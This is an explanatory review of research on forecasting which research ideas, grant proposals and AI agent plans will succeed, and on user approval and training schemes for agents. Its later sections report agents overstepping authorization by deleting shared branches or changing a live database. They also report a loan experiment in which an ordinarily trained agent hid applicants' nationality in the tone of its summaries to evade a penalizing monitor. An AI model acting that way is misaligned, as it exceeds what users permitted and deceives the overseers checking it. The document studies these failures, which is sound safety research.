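| Model, all test pairs | About 1,220 of 1,585 | 77.0% | 75% to 79% |
| Model, pairs that experts also judged | 29 of 45 | 64.4% | 50% to 77% |
| Majority of five experts, same pairs | 22 of 45 | 48.9% | 35% to 63% |
| Model, unpublished ideas | 21 of 33 | 63.6% | 47% to 78% |

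The model and the experts judged the same 45 pairs, so whether the model's lead could be luck depends on how often they disagreed. The seven-pair lead is statistically significant only if the experts were right on at most one of the pairs the model got wrong. The experiment is good evidence that a fine-tuned model can forecast better than chance, but weak evidence that it beats experts.

A model could also score well by using a shortcut, such as preferring longer descriptions. Wen and colleagues added the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas and found that this did not mislead the system. They also had a language model suggest other possible shortcuts and tested 289 of them. On average, the system was right 81% of the time when the shortcut pointed to the better idea and 69% when it did not. It seems to use such cues somewhat, but it doesn't depend on any one of them.

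#### Training a small model

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) found in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* that a much smaller model can learn the task. They built 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards, which list the scores of competing methods on a benchmark. As in the earlier study, an answer counted only if it was correct with the pair shown in both orders. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a model small enough to run on one good graphics card, from 20% to 77%. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 scored 61% without fine-tuning.

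The small model scored 77% on ideas from the same years and the same kinds of leaderboard as its training examples, but 46% on 705 pairs from other fields with results from 2024 or later. GPT-5 also scored 46% on those pairs. On a version of Wen and colleagues' test set, the best of the small models scored 67%.

Some of the small models had apparently learned that newer methods usually beat older ones. On the easiest pairs, most were more accurate when the newer idea was better, and one version justified its choices by calling an idea "more recent" although the descriptions had no dates. This rule works on leaderboards, where researchers keep improving on earlier entries, but it would not help a funder choose among proposals that are all new.

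### Predicting how much an idea will help

Choosing the better of two ideas doesn't show how much better it is. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) therefore asked five leading models from late 2026 to predict actual scores. None had special training for the task.

The experiments were changes to working programs for eight past competitions on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests. Three of the models proposed 288 changes and carried them out. For half of the changes, the models were told to improve the score, and for the other half, to propose something that looked reasonable but would make the score worse. Bansal and colleagues left out 19 changes because the runs failed or the predictions were unusable.

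| Model | R² (variance explained) | Right direction | Expected share of the best idea's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 62% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 42% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 36% |

The last column assumes that predictions and results follow bell curves. In that case, the idea a model ranks highest gives, on average, a fraction √R² of the gain from the best idea. This is the earlier result that the gain from selection is proportional to r, the square root of R². For Claude Opus 5.5, R² is 0.49, so the fraction is 0.70.

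Both gains in the rule are relative to the average idea, which may itself lower the score. Suppose the average idea lowers the score by 0.5 points and the best one raises it by 1.5, a difference of 2 points. The idea that Opus ranks highest would then raise the score by 0.9 points on average (−0.5 + 0.7 × 2).

A correlation of 0.70 is far higher than the 0.19 estimated for NIH panels, but Bansal and colleagues gave the models an easier task. The models saw the idea, the whole program, its current score and the exact changes to the code, while a reviewer of a proposal usually has only the idea. When the models saw only the idea, R² fell for the three strongest models, though the fall from the fullest prompt was clearly larger than chance only for Opus.

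Asking for harmful changes also widened the range of results, which makes a correlation stronger. If the predicted effects of the ideas an agent seriously considers were half as spread out, the range-restriction formula would lower the correlation from 0.70 to about 0.44. The highest-ranked idea would then give about 44% of the best idea's gain instead of 70%.

Accuracy also varied greatly between tasks. Opus's forecasts had an R² of 0.94 for a program that detects abusive comments but 0.39 for one that identifies dog breeds. GPT-6 Astra's R² ranged from 0.02 to 0.81. Someone with a new kind of task could not tell from the overall average how much to trust the forecasts.

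#### Whether the predictions were too cautious

All five models underestimated large effects. When an idea changed the score by two standard deviations, Opus typically predicted a change of about 1.2 and Kimi K3 a change of about 0.5. To measure this, Bansal and colleagues fitted a line to predicted changes against actual ones. Its slope was 0.61 for Opus, where 1 would mean the predictions had the right size.

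Even an ideal forecaster would underestimate the largest effects, because some are large for reasons nobody could foresee. If such a forecaster explained 49% of the variance, the slope from actual changes to predicted ones would be 0.49. Opus's slope is 0.61, so its predictions were, if anything, too extreme. The slope from predicted changes to actual ones is R² divided by the first slope, or 0.49 / 0.61 = 0.80. Each point of gain that Opus predicted therefore corresponded to about 0.8 points of actual gain on average, compared with 0.6 to 0.7 for the other models. Anyone using the forecasts to plan should reduce the predicted gains, as with any score used to choose a winner.

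#### How much is predictable at all

Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, so they could not tell how much of the unexplained half was due to chance. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) estimated this for a similar task by running 24 experiments nine times each. It also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from a description of each one and the earlier results in the same project, and measured their errors in units of the typical change from one experiment to the next.

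Repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.61, while chance variation alone would leave an error of at least 0.21. The best models had closed about half of the gap between the two. Jaffe and Sherburn project that models will have closed 90% of it by October 2030 if they keep improving at the current rate.

The true minimum is probably higher than 0.21, because the estimate leaves out differences in how programmers implement the same description. But those differences may be small. When Bansal and colleagues had two models implement the same 66 ideas, the results were nearly equal for 58.

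### Learning from earlier experiments

If knowing past results makes forecasters better, giving a model more of them should help. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that it does. The researchers collected 2,653 experiments in nine settings, such as training small language models or making a finished model run faster. They then had Claude Opus 5 predict the results of some experiments, with or without records of others. They put these records in the prompt, so the model didn't need fine-tuning.

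In five of the settings, records from the same setting raised the average rank correlation between predicted and actual gains (how closely the two orderings agree) from 0.51 to 0.77. Records from other settings also helped, though less. They raised the average from 0.63 to 0.73 in five settings where researchers train a model from scratch.

The records mattered more than the choice of model or how long it reasoned. In one setting, Wang and colleagues compared 13 models, and the weakest model with records (0.64) did slightly better than the strongest without them (0.62). Letting Opus 5 reason for longer raised its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, but with records it reached 0.89 even with the shortest reasoning.

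A language model also used the records better than simple statistical methods did. One of these methods predicts that a change will do about as well as the most similar changes in the records. Most changes involving Muon, a way of adjusting a model during training, had helped in other settings, so the statistical method predicted that another Muon change would help too. But the new setting already used Muon, and the change made results worse. Opus 5 predicted the loss almost exactly, even without the records.

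#### Choosing which experiments to run

Better forecasts are useful only if they lead to better choices. Wang and colleagues had Opus 5 choose three of 16 ideas and measured how far the best of the three fell short of the best of all 16. Giving the model records from the same setting reduced this shortfall by 58% on average.

Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, built forecasts into an AI research agent. At each step, the agent wrote 15 possible next versions of its program, and a language model chose one to run. The agent had 24 hours on one graphics processor for each of 20 tasks. Its results are on a scale where 1 equals the best published result.

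| How the agent chose the next version | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| A model compared the plans and code | 0.711 |
| A model also ran small pilot experiments | 0.729 |
| Ran all 15 and kept the best | 0.748 |

The last row is unrealistic because Foster and colleagues counted only the running time of the version the agent kept. Reading the plans and code achieved about 42% of the improvement that running everything would bring, and small pilots raised this to 70%. The pilots took part of the 24 hours, so the agent progressed slowly at first, but with either method it matched the random agent's final score in about 15 hours.

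Foster and colleagues had the model compare versions two at a time in a knockout tournament because language models were unreliable at predicting exact scores. Models also have trouble with long lists. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 chose the better of two machine-learning programs in 61.5% of 18,438 pairs. When it had to rank more programs at once, the rank correlation with their actual results was only about 0.23. Accuracy on pairs rose from 57% with the code alone to 61% when the model also had a written analysis of the data each program would use.

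### Experiments in the natural sciences

Models have done much worse at predicting laboratory results. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) wrote 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology from papers published after March 2025. Some were multiple choice, and others required a number or an explanation. The 15 models answered 14% to 26% of the questions correctly, and specialists in each subject answered about 20% correctly. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which are older than the ones Bansal and colleagues tested, so current models may do better.

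The specialists were much better than the models at recognizing which questions they could answer. They rated how feasible it was to predict each result without doing the experiment, and they were right about 5% of the time on the questions they rated lowest and about 80% of the time on those they rated highest. Since they averaged 20% overall, they can have given the highest rating to at most about a fifth of the questions. The models' ratings were almost useless, because their accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave.

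A funder could use this difference by acting on a forecast that is right 80% of the time and running an experiment when no such forecast is possible. The models' answers were also more accurate on the questions that specialists rated as feasible to predict. A funder could therefore ask specialists which results are predictable and use a model's forecasts only for those.

A model's reported confidence is sometimes a useful guide to its accuracy. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 was right more often when it reported higher confidence. That study concerned computer programs, and each question had only two possible answers, so a laboratory would need to check a model's confidence against results in its own field before relying on it.

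### Forecasting results or imitating reviewers

Research on AI scoring of grant applications has mostly tested whether models agree with human reviewers, not whether they can predict project outcomes. A model that reproduced a panel's scores exactly would predict outcomes only as well as the panel does.

In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026), Thelwall, Pride and colleagues used six models to score 2,267 applications to two UK research councils. Scores from the best model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, had an average rank correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average scores. The model's correlation with single reviewers was 0.19, slightly below the 0.24 between one reviewer and another. Its correlation with single members of the panels that scored the shortlisted applications was lower, at 0.14, compared with 0.38 between members.

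These results probably understate what current models could do. The applications were confidential, so Thelwall and colleagues could use only fairly small models that ran on the funder's secure server. They also had only two sections of each application.

Sandström and Thelwall (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, found a similar average correlation of 0.22 between models' and experts' scores for 142 Swedish medical fellowship applications from 1994. Models given only the titles and summaries agreed with the experts about as well as models given the full text. Sandström and Thelwall conclude that the models' scores are guesses based on patterns. A model may have learned, for example, which topics reviewers tend to like.

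Neither study followed the projects, so neither shows whether the models' scores predict results. Suppose UK reviewers forecast as well as NIH panels, with a correlation of 0.19, and the model's scores are related to outcomes only through what they share with the reviewers' scores. Since the model's scores have a correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers', their correlation with outcomes would be 0.26 × 0.19, or about 0.05. It could be much higher if the model's scores also reflect things that reviewers miss. Thelwall and colleagues cite one study that used outcomes. In that study, older machine-learning methods predicted several measures of success for projects at Fermilab, an American physics laboratory, but the predictions were not compared with expert scores.

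A language model that imitates reviewers can still save them time. La Caixa, a Spanish foundation, uses language models to find weak applications and sends those to two people for a quick check. It rejects an application at this stage only if both agree with the model. According to Sandström and Thelwall, this has slightly reduced the number of full reviews.

### Results the model may already have seen

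A model may forecast a past event correctly only because its training data included the outcome. Telling the model to ignore everything after a certain date doesn't solve the problem. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), models cannot reliably identify which of their knowledge comes from before that date.

Searching for information can also reveal the answer, even when the search is limited by date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes one such search that returned an article on how the US Electoral College works. The article was relevant to the query only because of the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, so its appearance in the results was a clue to what would happen. The most reliable test is to ask models about future events and wait for the outcomes.

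Wen and colleagues reduced the risk that the model had already read about the ideas by using recent papers and limiting the search to older ones. But only one idea in each pair had to be new, so the model could have read about the other. Their summaries of the ideas also came from papers whose authors already knew what had worked. The system was right 78% of the time when the winning idea had the more detailed description, and 71% of the time otherwise. The test on 33 pairs of unpublished ideas was less exposed to these problems, but the sample was very small.

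The models that Bansal and colleagues tested could not have read the results, since the ideas were new. But the competitions were old, and people have discussed many of them in public. In one, entrants had to predict which requests for a free pizza on Reddit would succeed. Claude Fable 5.1 proposed adding a column that shows whether the giver's name is known, which nearly reveals the answer. Opus predicted a gain of 2.96 standard deviations, and the actual gain was 2.75. Opus may have worked this out from the column's name or learned the trick from earlier discussions of the competition.

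### Failures that nobody published

Researchers seldom publish ideas that failed completely, so a model trained on papers has few examples of them. In both Wen's and Mule's data, even the losing idea was usually good enough for someone to publish it or use it as a comparison. A funder also has to recognize ideas that would never get that far. The shortage of failed ideas could explain why accuracy fell from 77% on published ideas to 64% on unpublished ones, although with 33 pairs the fall could also be chance.

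Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by running the experiments themselves, so their records include changes that did harm. For the same reason, they recommend that researchers keep full records of unsuccessful experiments. Such records are expensive to create from scratch, and theirs took about 172,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips.

A grant agency would have a harder time collecting proposals with known results. It has tens of thousands of old applications, but almost no results for the ones its panels rejected. Funding some proposals by lottery would provide a few, but they would take years to arrive, and by then the questions that matter in a field may have changed.

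### Proposals written for the model

Once a model's score affects who gets money, applicants have a reason to tailor their proposals to the model. Thelwall and colleagues list this among the risks of using AI in grant review. Applicants already tailor proposals to human panels, and promotional wording is associated with better odds of funding. But an applicant with access to the same model, or a similar one, can test a proposal on it as often as they like.

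Suppose rewording a proposal typically shifts its score by 0.3 standard deviations without changing the project. An applicant who tries 100 versions and submits the best one would gain about 0.75 standard deviations over an average version (0.3 × 2.51, where 2.51 is the expected maximum of 100 standard normal draws). If only some applicants did this, the funder would partly be rewarding persistence. If all did, the ranking would be less distorted, but they would all have wasted the effort.

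The existing tests provide little evidence about this risk. Mule and colleagues found that rewording the winning idea hardly affected their models' accuracy, but the rewording was not meant to raise the idea's score. Bansal and colleagues found no sign that models favour their own ideas. On average, a model's forecasts for its own ideas were only 0.01 standard deviations more optimistic than other models' forecasts for the same ideas. That is reassuring for an agent that ranks its own experiments, but those ideas came with their code, and the instructions for writing them ruled out any claim about how well they would work, which an applicant would be free to make.

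## People approving an AI agent's plan before it acts

AI agents that research a question, write software or book travel often give the user a plan before they start. The user then judges a proposal, much as a grant panel does. But approving the plan also gives the agent permission to act, which can be useful even if the user cannot predict how well the plan will turn out.

### How plan approval works

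Google's Deep Research agent, which searches the web and writes reports, is a simple case. According to Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps*, the app drafts a research plan, and the user either edits it or presses a button to start. The agent then works alone for about 5 to 10 minutes. Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent*, a guide for programmers, describes a version in which the user and the agent can revise the plan over several rounds before the research starts.

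Coding agents need tighter control because they can change and delete files. xAI's *Plan Mode* describes an agent that reads the code and drafts a plan but edits nothing until the user approves. xAI recommends this when requirements are unclear or changes are far-reaching, and suggests skipping it for obvious fixes.

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a user who approves a plan also chooses how closely to supervise the work that follows. According to the documentation page *Choose a permission mode*, the user can review each edit, accept all edits in advance, or use "auto mode", in which an automatic check determines which actions may go ahead. The user can also ask the agent to keep planning.

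In a permission prompt, the agent asks to take one action, such as running a command, rather than to carry out a whole plan. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that users of the coding agent Codex can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session. An automatic reviewer can approve some requests for them. A user who accepts a plan may therefore face dozens of further prompts or none.

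### What a plan leaves out

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested agents on everyday tasks, including a trip to Japan. The user wanted to travel from October 1 to 7, see a list of sights, visit the deer park in Nara on October 4, and pay no more than 10,000 yen a night for hotels. The agent's plan covered all of this correctly, although a plan can show only part of what will happen when it is carried out.

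| Part of the task | What the plan shows | What appears only during execution |
|---|---|---|
| Dates and sights | Whether the agent understood the request | Whether any available itinerary fits it |
| Itinerary | That the agent will choose one of the suggestions | What the suggestions are, and which one it chooses |
| Hotels | The price limit | Which hotels meet it |

The agent's usual error was choosing an itinerary that did not match the request. Without supervision, it produced a correct result only 6% of the time. A user who approved this plan would have understood it correctly but still got the wrong trip.

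*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that uses a web browser. Twelve people asked it how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the youth ticket price and estimated it, and only three of those six users noticed. Users could edit the agent's plan before it acted, but many such assumptions arise at points nobody can foresee when the plan is written.

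### Trust in flawed plans

The experiment by He and colleagues had 248 online participants and six tasks in a simulated environment, so it involved no real money. The plans were flawed for the three tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier and correct for the other three. The researchers assigned participants to four groups. One group could edit the plan, one could supervise each action during execution, one could do both, and one could do neither. Supervising meant approving the agent's next action, giving feedback on it, or replacing it with another.

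The table's second column shows how many people in the group with no involvement trusted the plan to produce a correct result. The other columns show how often each group got a correct result.

| Task | Trusted the plan | Correct with no involvement | Correct when editing the plan | Correct when supervising execution | Correct when doing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange (flawed plan) | 89% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
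| Credit card payment (flawed plan) | 79% | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| TV repair booking (flawed plan) | 90% | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Alarm setting (correct plan) | 94% | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Flight booking (correct plan) | 87% | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan (correct plan) | 81% | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | 87% | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

People trusted the flawed plans about as often (86%) as the correct ones (87%). Across all four groups, the rank correlation between a plan's quality and whether people trusted it was only 0.06. Trust also hardly varied between tasks, while the share of correct results ranged from 0% to 98%.

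The user had asked for two transactions, but the currency plan put both in one step. The agent could take only one action per step, so it always missed a transaction. The flaw was visible in the written plan, and the tutorial had explained the rule, but only 10% to 13% of the participants who could edit the plan ended up with a correct result.

He and colleagues suggest that people trusted flawed plans because the plans were clearly structured and covered most of what the user had asked for. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

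A reader who could find every mistake in a plan could still be wrong about its result. Such a reader would have rejected the credit card plan, which was imperfect but worked 78% of the time, and approved the plan for the trip to Japan, which had no flaws but almost always failed. Because the credit card plan usually worked, the 79% of people who trusted it were making a reasonable forecast.

In one experiment, people who thought a task was risky were less likely to trust its plan (rank correlation −0.29). All the riskier tasks had flawed plans, so the experiment cannot show whether higher stakes make people better at finding flaws.

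#### Editing and supervising

Neither editing the plan nor supervising execution changed average accuracy significantly, because each helped with some tasks and hurt with others. Editing helped with the currency exchange, where the original plan had a mistake. The alarm plan was already correct, so edits could only make it worse, and accuracy fell from 95% to 75% among people who could edit but not supervise. Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 did so at least once.

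Supervision helped most with the trip to Japan, where people could see the agent's choice of itinerary and correct it. Even so, more than three-quarters of those who supervised got the wrong trip. Both kinds of involvement took more mental effort and left people less confident.

Even with a correct plan, the agent failed in 235 of 717 runs (33%), mostly because it got a detail of an action wrong or could not produce a valid action. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, a model from early 2023, and current agents make such mistakes much less often. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people read plans than of how often agents now fail.

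### Choosing between two plans

*A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether people can tell which of two plans will work better. Language models wrote two plans for each of 300 mathematics and trivia questions. Participants saw both plans, chose the one they thought would help them more, and then had three minutes to answer the question using one of the two, assigned at random. They had a calculator for mathematics and web search for trivia. The 126 participants carried out plans 4,388 times in total.

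The researchers counted a plan as better if it led to faster and more accurate answers, after adjusting for each person's skill. The plan that most people preferred was the better one in 52% of the mathematics pairs and 56% of the trivia pairs. With 150 pairs of each kind, neither figure is clearly above the 50% expected from guessing.

These figures may understate people's judgement. Only about seven people carried out each plan, so chance sometimes decided which plan counted as better, and even a perfect judge would have scored below 100%. But in a comparison that avoids this problem, Balepur and colleagues found that people did about as well with the plan they had rejected as with the one they had chosen.

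The results were similar when an AI agent carried out the plans. People preferred the plan that worked better for an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o in 55% of the mathematics pairs and 49% of the trivia pairs. GPT-4o was not much better at judging which plans would help people, choosing the more helpful one 59% of the time in mathematics and 56% in trivia.

People preferred shorter plans and, for trivia, plans that repeated words from the question. Shorter plans did help with trivia, but none of the measured features predicted which mathematics plans would help.

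Some faults were impossible to see in advance. One question was which country the Auckland Aces' sport, cricket, originated in. People preferred a plan to look this up with a single search, but the search tool returned an irrelevant page. The other plan split the question into two searches, and everyone who used it answered correctly. Balepur and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts with the least helpful plans and found that in most of them, the person or agent had carried out a correct step badly.

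Both plans in a pair had passed a quality check, so the task was like ranking two good grant proposals. People seemed much better at rejecting obviously wrong plans. The researchers included some as attention checks, and only seven people failed those or the study's other checks. The researchers worry about the poor choices between good plans mainly because developers train models on this kind of preference.

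### Checking the work afterwards

Users' inability to judge a plan would matter less if they could reliably catch mistakes in the result. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested this by asking 12 employees of a large technology company whether answers from finished Magentic-UI tasks were correct. Half the answers were wrong. Participants checked some answers with the agent's ordinary record of its steps and others with a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions and linked each to the evidence.

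| Measure | Ordinary record | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new interface helped people catch errors faster but not more often. The two extra correct judgements came from people rejecting fewer right answers. People who accepted a wrong answer became more confident in it, perhaps because the interface put green check marks beside requirements that the agent had wrongly reported as complete.

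The study had only 12 participants, so it may have been too small to detect a moderate improvement in accuracy. But the participants missed nearly half of the errors even though they had the answer, the full record and a web browser. Someone approving a plan can't check the agent's results, because there aren't any yet.

An earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, also with 12 people, suggests why a plan can be reassuring. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when they saw a list of requirements and assumptions. Each format was shown with different answers, so the ones shown with the flowchart may have been harder to judge. But people who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process seemed reasonable.

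### How often users approve

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the approval rate for permission prompts at 93%.

People who review carefully can still have a high approval rate. If one command in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of all commands. Judging whether people are paying attention requires knowing how often they approve the harmful ones.

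Anthropic tested how often people reject dangerous commands by hiring 1,053 testers for a coding study and replacing one approval prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so people seem to pay less attention as they see more approval prompts. If the same testers rejected 3% of ordinary commands, as Claude Code's users do, their decisions would have an AUC of about 0.55, slightly better than chance.

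The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers. Its automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that constant prompts do not keep people safe, but points out that the check missed 11%.

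The 39% rejection rate suggests that users read plans more carefully than commands, but it doesn't show that they can predict which plans will fail. Users can send the agent back to keep planning, so some rejections probably mean that the user wants a different approach, not that they expect the plan to fail. Users may also ask for a plan mainly when a task is difficult or unclear, and those plans are more likely to need changes.

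As with rejected grant applications, nobody knows how rejected plans would have turned out. But a developer could find out much more easily than a funder, by running some of them on a copy of the user's project and comparing the results with those of approved plans.

Experienced users rely less on approving actions in advance. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction.

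### Whether the evidence from grants applies

An agent's plan should be easier to judge than a grant proposal because it usually covers minutes or hours of work instead of years, and its steps are more concrete. The user also sees the result soon and can learn from a bad decision, which grant reviewers can rarely do.

Mistakes are often easy to correct as well. Anthropic notes that people can test and compare software before releasing it, and estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public API are irreversible. A user can therefore approve a doubtful plan, check the result and try again, much as an investor can pay for a prototype before funding the whole company. This is harder in law or medicine, where checking the result may take as much expertise as producing it.

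Users also know what they want, whereas a grant panel has to guess what a whole field wants. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants often added their own preferences to the agent's plan. Someone booking a flight can see that the agent is looking for the cheapest ticket and tell it that arriving before noon matters more. So plan review is valuable even to a user who cannot forecast results at all.

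However, participants in the study by Balepur and colleagues judged short, concrete plans that took at most three minutes to carry out, and their choices were still close to guesses. The outcome of an easily understood plan can be hard to predict if it depends mostly on execution. This was also true of the AI-written research ideas that lost their lead once they were carried out.

Grant review panels seem better at rejecting weak proposals than at ranking good ones, but this pattern applies only partly to people approving an AI agent's plan. People rejected the obviously wrong plans in the attention checks, but most missed the flaw in the currency plan. Those participants were members of the public using an unfamiliar system. An engineer reading a plan to change a database they built would probably notice more, but neither experiment tested specialists on their own work.

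A failed grant usually wastes no more than its budget, but an agent can do damage that far exceeds the value of its task. For an agent, preventing a rare disaster may therefore matter more than choosing the plan with the best average result.

### Approval as permission

Approval that limits what an agent may do can prevent damage even without an accurate forecast. Suppose two plans in 100 would each cause $10,000 of damage, an average of $200 per plan. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of them, like the testers in Anthropic's study, would reduce the average loss to $173. A limit that stops the agent once its spending and damage total $500 would reduce it to $10, even if nobody could identify the two bad plans.

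Such limits work well for spending but not for every kind of harm. They can't cap the damage from a leaked password, for example, so the agent should have no access to the password. Strict limits also block some legitimate work.

A limit written in a plan may fail if the agent misreads or ignores it, so something other than the agent has to enforce it. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code users can write rules that block particular actions in every mode, including the one that skips permission prompts. A company could use such a rule to protect its live customer database, whatever plan an employee approves.

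Vague requests make it unclear what a user has permitted. Anthropic describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate versions of a program's code. The agent tried to delete branches on a shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on one computer. Another user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and it tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. In a third case, an agent tried to change the structure of a live database.

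Automatic checks also have trouble with this question. When Anthropic tested an early version of its check on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user had authorized, it let 17% of the actions through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as approval for the action.

A plan can prevent some of these misunderstandings by naming exactly which branches the agent will delete or which database it will change. It can also reserve some decisions for the user. In the Japan task, the user could have approved the search but asked to see the itineraries before the agent chose one. Magentic-UI asks for approval before any irreversible action. *ResearStudio* (Yang and Weng, 2025) describes a research agent that lets the user pause the work and edit the plan at any time.

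Anthropic argues that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this would slow the work without necessarily making it safer. The company benefits when customers let its agents work longer, but its argument fits the finding that testers caught fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts. A rule that required approval only for irreversible or costly actions would produce far fewer prompts, and people might read them more carefully.

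Approval also creates a record of who agreed to what, which helps settle who is responsible if something goes wrong. Holding the approver responsible is fair when the plan disclosed the problem. Someone who approves the deletion of a named database should answer for the loss, but someone who approved the plan for the trip to Japan could not have known that the agent would pick the wrong itinerary. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues warn that summaries of an agent's steps can create "an illusion of accountability", because people sign off on work they could not check. If approval shifted all the blame to the user, developers would also have less reason to prevent errors that no one could have seen in the plan.

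## Training an AI on advance approval or on results

People's judgements of plans can also be used to train the AI that writes them. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many actions, each action receives a numerical reward, and training makes the highly rewarded actions more likely. A developer could reward plans that people judge good in advance, or plans that turned out well. Rewarding results avoids relying on people's poor forecasts, but the model may learn tricks that nobody would have approved. This is called reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward in a way its developers would reject if they understood it. If the developer rewards approval instead, the model may never learn a good strategy that its overseer doesn't recognize.

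### Acting on predicted approval

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed "approval-directed" agents in 2014. His essay *Approval directed agents*, on Arbital, describes a person, Hugh, who oversees an AI agent, Arthur. Before acting, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each option if Hugh thought about it at length, then takes the option with the highest expected rating. In chess, Arthur would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, even if it could find better ones. Every action has to look good to both of them, so whichever of them is weaker limits the quality of the decisions.

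Arthur could still be useful, because it predicts Hugh's ratings and Hugh rarely has to give them. It could predict the ratings Hugh would give after hours of thought, with assistants and powerful computers. Hugh could also judge small steps, such as which lines of play to examine, and many of these might add up to a better move than he would have found.

Christiano also expects this design to fail less dangerously. If Hugh rates carelessly, Arthur will do careless work, and people will probably notice. A capable agent that pursues a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, has a reason to hide the problem.

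But Arthur may risk a rare disaster if Hugh's ratings only show which action is best. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a rating of 1 and every other action 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and turning back 0.01, so Arthur drives. If Hugh would instead rate driving onto a bridge that collapses at −1,000 and turning back from a safe one at 0.9, driving has an expected rating of about −9 and turning back about 0.9, so Arthur turns back.

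### Rewarding foresight but not later outcomes

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed a training method based on a similar idea. The name stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". For the first step of a task with n steps, the two methods train the model to maximize different quantities:

ordinary reinforcement learning: r₁ + expected value of (r₂ + r₃ + … + rₙ)

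MONA: r₁ + A₁

Here r₁ is the immediate reward, r₂ to rₙ are the rewards for later steps, and A₁ is the overseer's judgement of how useful the first step will be later. MONA trains the second step on r₂ + A₂, and so on. If a plan produces a reward at step 5, ordinary training gives step 1 some of the credit, but MONA gives it none.

One test used invented loan applications. An AI agent had to summarize each application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the loan from the summary alone. The decision earned 1 point if it matched the official answer and lost 1 point if it did not. The researchers had deliberately made the official answers always favour Welsh applicants over English ones. The applicant's income and expenses pointed to the official answer only 70% of the time, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points, while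 one that used it could average 1. A separate model penalized any summary that mentioned or hinted at nationality.

With ordinary training, the agent scored well above 0.4 and almost never incurred the penalty. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. It praised the "very low debt-to-income ratio" of a Welsh teacher earning $61,468 and spending $61,113, but warned that an otherwise identical English teacher had "very little disposable income". When the researchers switched the nationalities, the agent's decisions became much less accurate.

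The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and switching nationalities made no difference. A slanted summary could raise the reward for the later decision by up to 0.6 points, but MONA did not credit the summary with any of that gain. The agent therefore had no incentive to slant the summary, even though the overseer would not have noticed.

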